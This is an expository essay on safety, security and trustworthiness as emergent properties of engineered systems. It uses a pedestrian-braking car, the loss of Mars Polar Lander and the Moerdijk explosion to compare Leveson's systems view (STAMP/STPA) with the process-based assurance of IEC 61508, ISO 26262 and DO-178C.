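# Safety, security and trustworthiness as emergent properties: how they are designed into a system and how their presence is shown

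## What it means to call safety, security and trustworthiness emergent

In engineering, an emergent property is a property of a whole system that depends on how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings, and that no part has alone. Safety is the usual example. A bolt or a page of flight software cannot be safe in the sense that an aircraft can, because the harm it might do depends on what engineers attach it to and where the whole machine flies. Many engineers think the same is true of security and trustworthiness, and conclude that nobody can implement safety the way a programmer implements a function. A team has to design for it and then convince somebody else that the design succeeded. Certification is a formal judgement by an authority or an independent third party that a system meets stated requirements. Designing for safety and showing that the design succeeded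 have become harder now that manufacturers put learned components into cars, aircraft and medical devices, because these components get their behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote.

Engineers divide a system's requirements into functional ones, which state what it does, and non-functional ones, which state how well or within what limits it does it. "Brake when a person steps into the road" is functional. "React within half a second" and "let no outsider trigger the brakes" are non-functional. Safety and security are usually classed as non-functional, but the categories overlap. An emergency brake, for example, is a function whose only purpose is safety. Engineers who add one turn part of a wanted property into something they can build and test, which is called functionalisation.

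### A car that brakes for pedestrians

An imaginary car with automatic emergency braking will serve as an example. A camera behind the windscreen sends pictures to a pedestrian detector, a neural network that its developers trained on labelled street scenes. The detector outputs the position of each person it finds. Conventional software then calculates the distance and closing speed and decides whether to brake. If so, a controller builds up pressure in the brakes, and friction between the tyres and the road slows the car. The detector is the only learned component. The manufacturer intends the system for town streets at up to 50 km/h, dry or wet, by day or under street lamps. The conditions in which a system is intended to work are called its operational design domain.

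Suppose the detector finds an adult at 25 metres every time, and the electronics then need half a second before the brakes engage. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car covers 7 metres in that half second. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so on dry asphalt, where the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 12 metres. It stops after 19 metres, 6 metres short of the pedestrian. If rain halves the grip, the braking distance doubles to 24 metres and the total rises to 31, so the car is still travelling at about 25 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

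No part has broken, since the detector found the person at the specified range and the controller applied the specified pressure. The error is in the relation between detection range, speed and grip, and engineers could fix it by fitting a longer-range detector or better tyres, or by lowering the top speed whenever the wipers run. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives a similar example in *Safety-III* (2026). A car travelling at 100 miles per hour on a wet road may be unable to stop in the required distance, even though its brakes work well at lower speeds. *When Openness Fails* (2025) identifies the same features in a self-driving car: the connection between the brake and the driving software, the required braking distance, and the dashboard alerts that give feedback.

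Safety engineers call the collision an accident, or loss. The hazard is the state that precedes it, in which the car is moving too fast to stop within the distance at which it can detect a person. That state also exists on an empty wet street, where only luck prevents harm. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid the hazard; here, the stopping distance must never exceed the detection range. Verification checks that the parts meet their specifications, and validation checks that the specification describes the right system. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that neither generally captures how a complex system will behave in real use. That is too pessimistic for a condition as obvious as rain, which any competent validation would include, but the warning does apply to conditions nobody thought of.

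### Reliability and security

The detector in the wet street was perfectly reliable, in that it did what its specification required every time. Leveson has long argued against treating reliability as a stand-in for safety. Her column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* in Communications of the ACM (2020) compares firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun, its reliability and the pull of the trigger are the same in both places, but the safety differs. Leveson concludes that safety depends on context while reliability does not. This slightly overstates the difference, because engineers quote reliability for stated conditions, and a camera that is reliable in spring may fog up in January. But judging the gun's safety also requires knowing who is standing in front of it, which no specification of the gun contains.

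Reliability is not necessary for safety either. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) points to the many systems that work safely with imperfect parts. The car may still be safe with a camera that drops out once a week, provided the car then slows down and hands control to an alert driver. A more sensitive detector does not always make a car safer. Tuning it to miss fewer people usually makes it detect more people who are not there, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow risks being hit from behind.

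Kroll and colleagues therefore count a model's benchmark scores as component properties, even when the benchmark has "safety" in its name. They call good scores necessary for responsible design, which seems to conflict with the point about imperfect parts. The two claims conflict less when we consider whether the rest of the system can detect a failure. The rest of a car can easily detect a camera outage and compensate for it, but a pedestrian the detector misses leaves no trace in its output, so the other parts have nothing to respond to.

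Faults also differ in how many cars they affect. A connector that shakes loose is random wear, and it affects only a small fraction of cars. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or training, and every copy has it. If the training pictures contained hardly any wheelchair users, every car in the model range may be poor at detecting them, and a second identical detector in each car would not help. Safety standards address systematic faults by prescribing rigour in development, graded by risk into integrity levels. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has levels that run up to D for the most critical parts.

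Security differs from safety by intent. Hessami and Karcanias (2010), in *Systems Assurance, Complexity and Emergence*, define safety as freedom from harm to people through unintentional causes, random or systematic, and security as freedom from loss through deliberate acts. The car has a safety problem if low sun blinds the detector, and a security problem if somebody sends the brake controller a forged message that the road is clear. The pedestrian is in the same danger in both cases. Hessami and Karcanias separate the threat, which usually comes from outside, from the vulnerability, which is a flaw in the system. Engineers can look for vulnerabilities while they design, but they can hardly list every future threat. Evidence of security therefore becomes less reliable over time, because attackers, unlike natural hazards such as low sun, study the car for weaknesses.

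### Trustworthiness is a bundle

Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, concede that trustworthiness has no generally accepted definition. They treat it as a set of aspects that the user chooses, possibly for each project. Their candidates include safety, security, privacy, usability, ethical and legal compliance, reliability, availability, maintainability and intended functionality. A city buying a fleet of the braking cars might insist on privacy because the cameras film pedestrians, while a mining company using them on a closed site might leave it out. The word "trustworthy" on a certificate therefore means little unless the reader knows which aspects were chosen.

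The aspects can also conflict. Putzer and Wozniak mention security and usability as a traditional conflict, and add that safety and security may support or exclude each other. For example, doors that unlock after a crash help rescuers but also a thief who can fake the crash signal. Measurement cannot settle such conflicts, so the project team has to decide how to resolve them.

Lists of such properties are less strict than the theory behind them. Putzer and Wozniak call all their aspects non-functional, although one of them is intended functionality. Hessami and Karcanias list cost as an emergent property, but the total purchase price of a car's parts is just the sum of their individual prices.

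### What the word "emergent" adds

The philosopher G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergent" in 1875 to distinguish effects that do not add up from those that do, which he called resultant (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Emergence*). A car's mass is resultant because it is the sum of the masses of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes a stricter test from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Part of the test is whether a property survives taking the parts apart and putting them together differently. Moving a car's camera from the windscreen to the boot leaves its mass unchanged but stops it from braking for pedestrians.

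Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles of the lower level. Consciousness is a common candidate for strong emergence. The engineers' claim does not require strong emergence. In the wet street example, the collision follows from range, speed and grip alone.

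The weak sense fits better, though not exactly, since safety is hardly unexpected when designers aim for it. They are surprised by accidents. The IET's *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a briefing from the British engineering institution, describes emergent properties as belonging to no single element and as possibly unforeseen by the designers. Only the first part of this description is essential, because whether a property is a surprise depends on how much the designers knew.

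The strength of the claim that a property is emergent depends on what one may use to deduce the property. A web essay also titled *Emergent Properties* uses gases to make this point. If "emergent" means only that one cannot deduce the property from the parts taken singly, then pressure and volume are emergent, and the claim is true but weak. If it means that one cannot deduce the property even from the parts together with their relations, the claim is stronger, and for the braking car in the rain it is false. Engineers mostly need the weaker claim, extended to include the surroundings, because they tend to test parts and also need to examine how those parts interact with each other and with their surroundings.

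A safety goal for the whole system may also use terms that don't apply to its parts. Black and Koopman observe that "collision" belongs in the top safety goal of an autonomous car but has no meaning for the brake or the steering. Rushby repeats this observation in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, but suspects that talk of emergence mostly hides ignorance. Somebody has to translate "no collisions" into requirements on pressures, ranges and reaction times, and the translation can leave things out. It may still be possible to calculate the safety of the whole from good descriptions of the parts and their arrangement. Joining components into a system is called composition, and a property composes if the whole has it whenever the parts do. Detection at 25 metres and good brakes did not compose into a safe stop in the rain, but they might have if the design had included a speed limit and a rule for wet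 roads.

### One claim or three?

Putzer and Wozniak state the engineers' position compactly. Non-functional properties enter a system through the methods that a team applies and through the way it implements the functional requirements. For that reason they call these properties emerging, "i.e. not directly implementable". The sentences that follow add a duty to build the properties in and a rule about proof. The two engineers wrote this to motivate a development lifecycle, meant as the core of a German standard; a guide on the same subject is now in force, including VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025). Their position contains three claims:

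- Location: no component has the property.
- Design: engineers must build the property in during design.
- Evidence: process documentation, suitable methods and the capability of the designers show that the system has it.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. If the braking car is confined to a fenced track with no pedestrians, it no longer endangers them, although no designer has changed the car. So a property can lie in no component and still change after design is over. Welding shows that the evidence claim does not need the location claim. The strength of a weld belongs to the weld, yet manufacturers rely on records of qualified procedures and certified welders. They do so because a test that breaks the weld also destroys the product, not because the weld's strength is emergent. A team might also accept the location and design claims but reject the evidence claim,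 ignoring its own paperwork and testing finished cars by driving them at dummies in the rain.

The design claim has the widest support. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that in systems with millions of lines of software, assurance after the fact is very difficult and late changes are likely to introduce new problems. The IET adds that early decisions commit a high proportion of a system's lifetime cost. These arguments are about what is practical, and they do not show that adding safety late is impossible.

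The claim about evidence needs more care, because Putzer and Wozniak also write that trustworthiness emerges from all activities of the engineering phase, which is a different relation from interaction among parts. Suppose two identical cars run identical software on the same streets, but one team kept thorough records and the other lost its files. If safety depends only on the parts, their interactions and the surroundings, the cars are equally safe, but there is more reason to believe that the documented one is safe. Careful work may well cause safety, while the record of that work is a sign of it. How reliable a sign it is remains an empirical question.

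Three views of these claims compete. Those who hold the systems view, most prominently Leveson, start from where the property resides and treat accidents as a loss of control over interactions. Those who hold the process view, including Putzer and Wozniak, rely on process evidence (plans, records, methods, reviews and people's qualifications). Those who hold the product view want the property specified and then want product evidence about the finished system (proofs, analyses, tests and operating data). All of them can write an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system has a stated property in a stated use, and they broadly agree that these properties should be designed in early. They disagree about whether the safety of the whole can be derived from the stated properties of its parts, how much tests and past operation can show, and whether disciplined development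 is evidence of a safe result. On the last question, holders of the systems view can be as critical of the process view as holders of the product view are. For example, according to a later Communications of the ACM column on certification, more rigour in development does not prevent flawed requirements, the most important software problem in complex systems.

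## The systems view: safety depends on how the parts interact

Proponents of the systems view argue that accidents can result not only from broken parts but also from interactions between parts that all work as specified, as in the wet street example, and that such accidents become more common as software controls more machinery. Engineers therefore have to control how the parts interact, which is why Leveson treats safety as a control problem.

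Her 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Nothing had broken, and leaving the controls alone is a sensible response to most faults. To see why it was wrong here, somebody would have had to consider the alarm rule and the chemistry together.

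The standard protection against broken parts is redundancy, or spare parts that can take over. Redundancy would not have helped at the reactor, and it can add new interactions. Leveson mentions an experimental NASA aircraft that flew with two versions of its control system. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the extra software that managed the redundancy.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

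NASA's Mars Polar Lander fell silent on 3 December 1999 as it prepared to enter the Martian atmosphere. Its designers had planned the silence, but the lander should have resumed contact from the surface and never did. It had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, since otherwise the lander might tip over. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the laboratory that managed the mission, gives the probable sequence:

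1. About 1,500 metres up, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs swung out. The jolt made the sensors give a false signal of contact, which in ground tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more therefore registered, and the software stored the result.
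3. The legs stopped shaking and the sensors correctly read "no contact" again, but no line of code cleared the stored result.
4. About a minute later the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, and the software began to use the touchdown data. It first looked for sensors stuck in the "contact" position, found none, and passed them all as healthy.
5. With a healthy sensor and a stored touchdown, the software shut down the engines. The lander, already descending at 13 metres per second, fell the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22.

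One line of code that cleared the stored result would have prevented this. Engineers discovered the fault while testing a similar lander intended for 2001. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and let go, but the engines still shut down.

This sequence is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL could not exclude six other plausible causes, such as a landing site too steep or rocky for the lander to survive, but the review board had little doubt about the reconstruction. Tests after the loss support it. Spaceflight Now reported that in four of five tests of the 2001 lander, the landing sensors tripped when the legs deployed.

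Each design decision had a good reason. The software started reading the sensors early to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. The brief false signals were normal for such sensors, and the mechanical engineers had seen them in a June 1997 test. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) calls the loss a component interaction accident: the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered every interaction between them.

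This is right about the legs but needs a qualification about the software. The system requirements stated that the sensor data should not be used until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. The software met its own specification, but that specification omitted this requirement. Even including it might not have saved the lander, since it did not mention false signals, and a programmer could have read it as forbidding only the shutdown, not the storing of a result.

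Conventional methods also came closer to catching the fault than Leveson's account suggests. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists at JPL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a loss to the events that could produce it. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but the team accepted the description of the software and its testing given by Lockheed Martin, the builder. Lockheed Martin had tested the leg deployment with the flight software running in June 1998, but the sensors were wrongly wired, and nobody repeated the test after technicians corrected the wiring. The loss therefore doesn't show that failure-based analysis can't find dangerous interactions. Identifying a danger helps little if the people who know about the sensors and the people who know about the code don't share what they know, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not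 attend the software reviews.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson built these ideas into STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general explanation of how accidents happen. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller, which can be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its representation of the process's current state. A pilot's process model is an understanding of where the aircraft is and what it is doing, while a program's may be a few stored variables. An accident happens when interactions among the parts violate a safety constraint and the system's controls do not prevent the violation.

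John Thomas, Leveson's colleague at MIT, uses a control loop to explain the loss of Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Introduction* (2024). In his account, the computer issued an unsafe command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft was still in the air. It did so because feedback from the vibrating legs had caused its process model to show the spacecraft on the ground. A process model can also be wrong because feedback arrives late or not at all, or because the designers made a mistake in it from the start.

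Managers and regulators are controllers too, with their own process models. The managers of the lander project had to reach Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and many technical areas each depended on a single person. JPL's board thought these conditions led to the breakdown in communication between groups. In STAMP, these conditions are as much a part of the explanation of the accident as the missing line of code.

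Leveson applies the model to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the liquid in it, ethylbenzene, began to react with the catalyst and produce gas. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it. The protection system and the valves worked as designed. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. A plant can become unsafe while its design stays the same, so STAMP applies the idea of control to operation as well as design.

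The model also changes what investigators look for. In *Safety-III* Leveson states that there is no such thing as a root cause. Her 2004 paper had supported this with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. A pilot who wanted the radio beacon Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, Romeo, and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the keystroke led to the turn, among them the pilot's haste, the airline's training, and a chart that labelled the beacon differently from the computer. Each fully explains the events, so the choice of one may depend more on the investigator than on the crash. This is a good argument against ending an investigation at the pilot's error, but it is less useful to an airline that can afford only two changes this year and needs to know which of the seven matter most.

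*Safety-III* also credits the systems approach with aviation's very low accident rates. Leveson gives no figures that separate the approach's contribution from those of better engines, strict certification and the older failure-based methods, which aviation used throughout the same period. Aviation's record is equally consistent with the systems view and the process view.

### Security and AI

STAMP covers security with little change, because an analyst who asks how a constraint could fail doesn't at first need to know whether the cause is deliberate. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues independently that security belongs to the system as a whole, because a sound component gives little protection if attackers can go around it or undermine the layer beneath it. In the braking car, engineers might cryptographically sign every message to the brake controller, but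 a thief could still forge messages after reading the key from the socket that garages use for diagnostics.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the corresponding claim about AI in the title of a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. A language model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, because the harmful part may be a link that the user adds afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, for example in email filters. Their argument is strongest for outputs like this email, which are harmless in most settings, and weaker for outputs that would be dangerous almost anywhere, because those can be judged with little knowledge of the setting.

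### STPA on the braking car

Engineers apply the STAMP theory mainly through a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide for people starting to use it on a real project. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to loss. The example of the car on the wet street illustrates these steps.

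The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the death or injury of a person outside the car. The hazard, as before, is that the car is moving too fast for its detection range.

The next step is to draw the control structure. Suppose the engineers have already dealt with rain by adding a speed limiter. The braking software is then a controller with two commands, one to brake and one to limit the speed. Its feedback consists of the car's speed, an estimate of the road's grip, and the positions of any people the learned detector finds. The driver is a second controller. The manufacturer is above both. It chose the training pictures and decided where customers may use the system.

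In the third step, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give each command, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. On the wet road, where the car can slow by only 4 metres per second each second, the highest speed from which it can stop within 25 metres is about 44 km/h, so the engineers set the limiter to that speed. One unsafe control action is for the software to allow 44 km/h on a wet road when the detector can find people only at less than 25 metres.

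The fourth step is to work out how this could happen. Perhaps it is dark and raining, and the training pictures included few people with umbrellas. The detector now finds someone with an umbrella at 15 metres instead of 25. It reports the positions of the people it finds but not its current detection range, so its output is the same for an empty street as for one it cannot see properly. The software's process model still contains a fixed range of 25 metres. The car approaches at 44 km/h, detects the pedestrian at 15 metres, and is still travelling at about 32 km/h when it hits them.

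The analyst derives a design constraint from this scenario. The speed limit must depend on the detection range in the current conditions, and if the car cannot determine that range, it must assume the shortest range it is approved for. With a range of 15 metres, the limit on a wet road falls to about 33 km/h.

A failure-based analysis would probably have listed "detector misses pedestrian" too. Analysing the control loop also reveals the second half of the problem, the fixed 25 metres in conventional software that nobody would think of as faulty. But STPA does not supply the figure of 15 metres, which somebody has to measure, or show that a car can estimate its own detection range in the rain. It produces requirements but does not establish whether a learned component can meet them.

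### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. She considers the best to be a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which compared STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the process industry's usual method, at a fertiliser plant. In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant's design, looking for deviations such as "no flow" and asking what each would cause.

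The system under study removed carbon dioxide, using both automatic and human controls. A HAZOP team analysed it before the plant started up and produced 436 actions, but missed a requirement to cut off a seal-gas valve when another unit, the methanator, shut down. This omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA using only the general design information available before start-up and, by Leveson's account, without knowing about the fire. Each team included people with more than ten years' experience of its method. Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves, and the researchers concluded that the results differed mainly in what the HAZOP had not adequately considered.

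The study used a real plant, qualified teams and a real incident as the test, which is better than most comparisons of engineering methods. Its weakness is that HAZOP had already failed to predict the fire chosen as the test, so the result could not favor HAZOP. A fairer test would also include plants where HAZOP caught the problem, to see whether an STPA team catches it too. We also can't learn from a single incident how often either method flags hazards that would never occur. The person who presents the study as the best available is also the inventor of STPA.

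Leveson objects that in the other published comparisons, the HAZOP teams are usually expert, while the STPA teams are often inexperienced and do the analysis badly, frequently on very simple systems. This may well be true, but it implies that the result depends heavily on who does the analysis.

### Objections and replies

STPA takes work. If the analyst considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe, a system with twenty commands gives eighty combinations to examine, and each can have several scenarios. Leveson wrote in 2011 that experience so far showed the new approach to be less expensive and easier to use than existing techniques, but she gave no cost figures. The amount of work probably depends heavily on how early in the design the analysts start.

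Every step depends on the analyst's judgement, beginning with what to include in the control structure. If the analyst leaves out the manufacturer's choice of training pictures, the analysis may miss the umbrella scenario. This reliance on judgement is awkward for a theory that criticises event chains as subjective. Thomas (2025) responds in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* with a formal structure for writing scenarios, intended partly for newcomers who get stuck. More structure should make two analysts' results more alike, though both can still overlook the same thing. Leveson does not expect tools to replace judgement. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her 2011 book, she predicts that expert review, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, will find most safety-related errors in specifications.

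It is also hard to know when to stop looking for scenarios. Thomas's structure gives reviewers a way to look for gaps, but only among scenarios that follow from the control structure as drawn. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from the MIT group's site, acknowledges that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that they can still prevent whole classes of accident. The speed limit, for example, protects the pedestrian with the umbrella and anyone else the detector finds late for reasons the analyst never considered, provided the car has assumed a short enough range.

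STPA still does not produce a number for risk, because STAMP defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. An authority that requires fatal accidents to be rarer than a stated rate therefore cannot get a design's accident rate from an STPA. Leveson answers that the accuracy of such numbers is controversial for complex systems. Doubtful numbers are a poor guide, but an authority still needs some way to compare two designs that both have every identified constraint in place.

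The Dutch safety researcher John Stoop asks whether safety is a state of a system or a property of it. The braking car is in a safe state whenever it drives slowly along a dry, empty street, even if its limiter is badly designed. Leveson uses both ideas, treating a hazard as a state and safety as an emergent property. Her 2011 book also defines safety as the absence of accidents, which, taken literally, would make a badly designed car safe for as long as it happened to avoid one. The control model suggests that safety is better understood as a property, the system's capacity to stay out of hazardous states in its intended surroundings. On that reading, a winter without collisions is a series of safe states and only weak evidence of the property that a certifier cares about.

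A capacity of this kind can also disappear when the surroundings change, as it did at Moerdijk. Leveson therefore wants engineers to record the assumptions behind each safety decision next to the design, where the people who later change or operate the system will find them. For the car, one entry would give the detection range in rain, the tests that support it, and the speed limit that depends on it. A supplier who later proposes a cheaper camera would know which calculation to repeat.

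## The process view: safety comes from disciplined engineering and is shown by its records

Leveson treats records of design assumptions as a guide for later changes. Proponents of the process view also treat such records as evidence of safety. An assessor cannot find every mistake in a braking system, but can check whether its developers looked for mistakes methodically and were qualified to find them. Three standards apply this idea: IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics; ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles; and DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept for airborne software.

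### Wear and mistakes

The best argument for relying on process starts from the difference between wear and mistakes. Suppose the pressure sensors in the car's brakes fail at random, on average once in a million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 300 hours a year, totals 30 million hours, so the manufacturer can expect about 30 sensor failures a year without knowing which cars will have them. *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes IEC 61508 for the principle behind such calculations, that equipment with many components fails at predictable rates but unpredictable times.

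The fixed detection range of 25 metres in the braking software is a systematic fault. How often it causes trouble depends on the weather and where people cross the road. The fault has a failure rate in principle, but an engineer would have to know about the fault to calculate the rate beforehand, and would then correct the fault instead.

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of the third edition of IEC 61508's first part, states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It nevertheless lets a developer claim the numerical target for a safety function after meeting all the requirements, which are based on experience and judgement from industry. The claim that a system meets its target can therefore rest on a calculation for failures caused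 by wear, but for those caused by mistakes it rests on a convention that sufficiently careful work is enough.

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) explains where aviation's target for catastrophic failures comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If the aircraft have ten critical systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are a hundred such conditions. For none of them to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each may occur at most about once in a billion hours. Rushby doubts that anyone can accurately predict or measure failure rates below about one in a thousand for systems that depend heavily on software. Certification authorities have to decide before an aircraft carries passengers, so they need some other reason for confidence, and the quality of the engineering is an obvious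 candidate.

Process evidence is also available early. A reviewer can point out a hazard the engineers missed while the car exists only as drawings, but operating data arrive only after customers have started driving it.

### From the hazard to the integrity level

Under IEC 61508, a team defines the scope of its system, analyses the hazards and risks, writes overall safety requirements, and allocates them to electronic systems or to other measures, such as a fence. Each safety function is given a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3*, a guide from an equipment maker, gives the required risk reduction as a factor of 10 to 100 at level 1 and 10,000 to 100,000 at level 4. IEC does not allow a team to claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 demands for a single system that acts only when needed, or below one in a billion hours for a single system that works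 continuously.

The integrity level belongs to the whole safety function. A sensor or a program instead has a systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for how confident one can be that mistakes in it will not undermine the function. IEC notes that developers can apply the standard to a part, but that doing so does not give the part a final integrity level. The process view is therefore consistent with the claim that no component is safe on its own.

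Under ISO 26262, a team uses three ratings to assign a level from A to D. Suppose the braking software crashes in town and the car does not brake when a pedestrian steps into the road.

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. A car travelling at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so the team chooses S3.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could do harm. E4 applies to situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. This car spends most of its time on streets with pedestrians, so the team chooses E4.
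- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the people involved can still prevent the harm. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could do so, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer. The driver is supposed to be watching and has a working pedal, but some will react too late. The team chooses C2.

A table in the standard assigns level C to this combination. If no rating is zero, the level in the table follows from the sum of the ratings: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Here the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

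Controllability is the least certain of the three ratings. If the manufacturer lets drivers look at their phones while the system is on, fewer than 90% of them will brake in time and the level rises to D. If the team decides that 99% will, the level falls to B. The software is the same in both cases, so the level depends on how the software is used, as one would expect of an emergent property. The level also depends on the company's guess about drivers, and an optimistic guess would save the company money.

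### What a higher level demands

For level C, the team must show by calculation that random hardware failures will defeat the safety goal less than once in ten million hours. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that developers leave mistakes out of this calculation and manage them through rigorous development.

Rigour here means using prescribed methods. ISO 26262 has tables that mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. For example, a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car brakes if a person is in its path, the distance is short and the driver is not overriding the system. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition matters.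 ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC only at level D. At level C it highly recommends a weaker criterion, which only requires the tests to take every branch in the code. A team may use other methods if it can justify them.

Records connect the steps of development. For the car, the safety goal of braking for a person in its path leads to a requirement that crashed software restart within a stated time, then to the code that restarts it, and then to a test and its result. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow this chain in both directions. The reviewer can then find gaps where a requirement has no test, and code that needs an explanation because no requirement calls for it.

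The loss of Mars Polar Lander shows how trace tables can help. The software specification omitted a system requirement. A complete trace table would have had an empty cell beside that requirement, and somebody would have had to fill it or explain it. The software team would then at least have had a reason to ask what the requirement was for.

Someone other than the developers then assesses the work. For level C, ISO 26262 requires an assessor from another team with a different direct superior. For level D, the assessor must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and the authority to release the product. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, requires an independent person at level 1 and an independent organisation at level 4. After the assessment, a named person releases the product. The manufacturer keeps monitoring the product in use, and after a change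 the team returns to the appropriate step of the lifecycle.

DO-178C states its requirements as objectives. How many apply depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Some objectives require independence, which generally means that someone other than an item's author must check it.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Requiring independence |
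|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Moving from level B to level A adds only two objectives but twelve independent checks, so the two levels differ mainly in who does the checking. One of the added objectives is MC/DC, a test coverage criterion. Some certification experts told Rushby that its real benefit is better requirements, not more testing. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are extremely detailed. If the experts are right, much of the benefit comes before anyone runs a test, when the team has to write down what every condition is for, and the number of tests passed does not measure it.

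The "process evidence" in the table includes much evidence about the product. Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification: reviews, analyses and tests of the requirements, design and code, and checks on the tests themselves. DO-178C still belongs to the process view because it prescribes which checks a team must carry out, and because the authority's confidence depends more on whether those checks are complete and independent than on any measured result.

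### Evidence about people

Many of these steps depend on judgement. A standard can require somebody to rate controllability, but it cannot ensure that the rating is sensible. This is why Putzer and Wozniak list the capability of the designers as a third kind of evidence.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires everyone responsible for safety activities to be competent for their duties. A company must consider each person's training, experience and qualifications, their knowledge of the technology and of safety engineering, and their familiarity with the relevant law. It must demand more where the consequences of failure are worse, the integrity level is higher or the design is newer, and it must document the result. IEC (2026) lists more detailed competence requirements among the changes in the third edition, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*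 gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

ISO 26262 similarly requires a company to ensure that people doing safety work have sufficient skills, and to produce evidence of how it manages competence. The evidence is often a table of roles and required skills, backed by training certificates and project histories. For the braking car, one row might state that whoever rates controllability must know the research on drivers' reaction times. DO-178C instead relies on independent checks of programmers' work, and none of its 71 objectives concerns their qualifications.

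Such files show what people know better than they show the conditions in which people work. Much of the lander's development staff worked 60-hour weeks, which no training certificate would reveal. ISO 26262 separately requires the company to provide the resources that functional safety needs, but an assessor can verify a certificate more easily than establish whether a team had enough time.

### A lifecycle for autonomous systems

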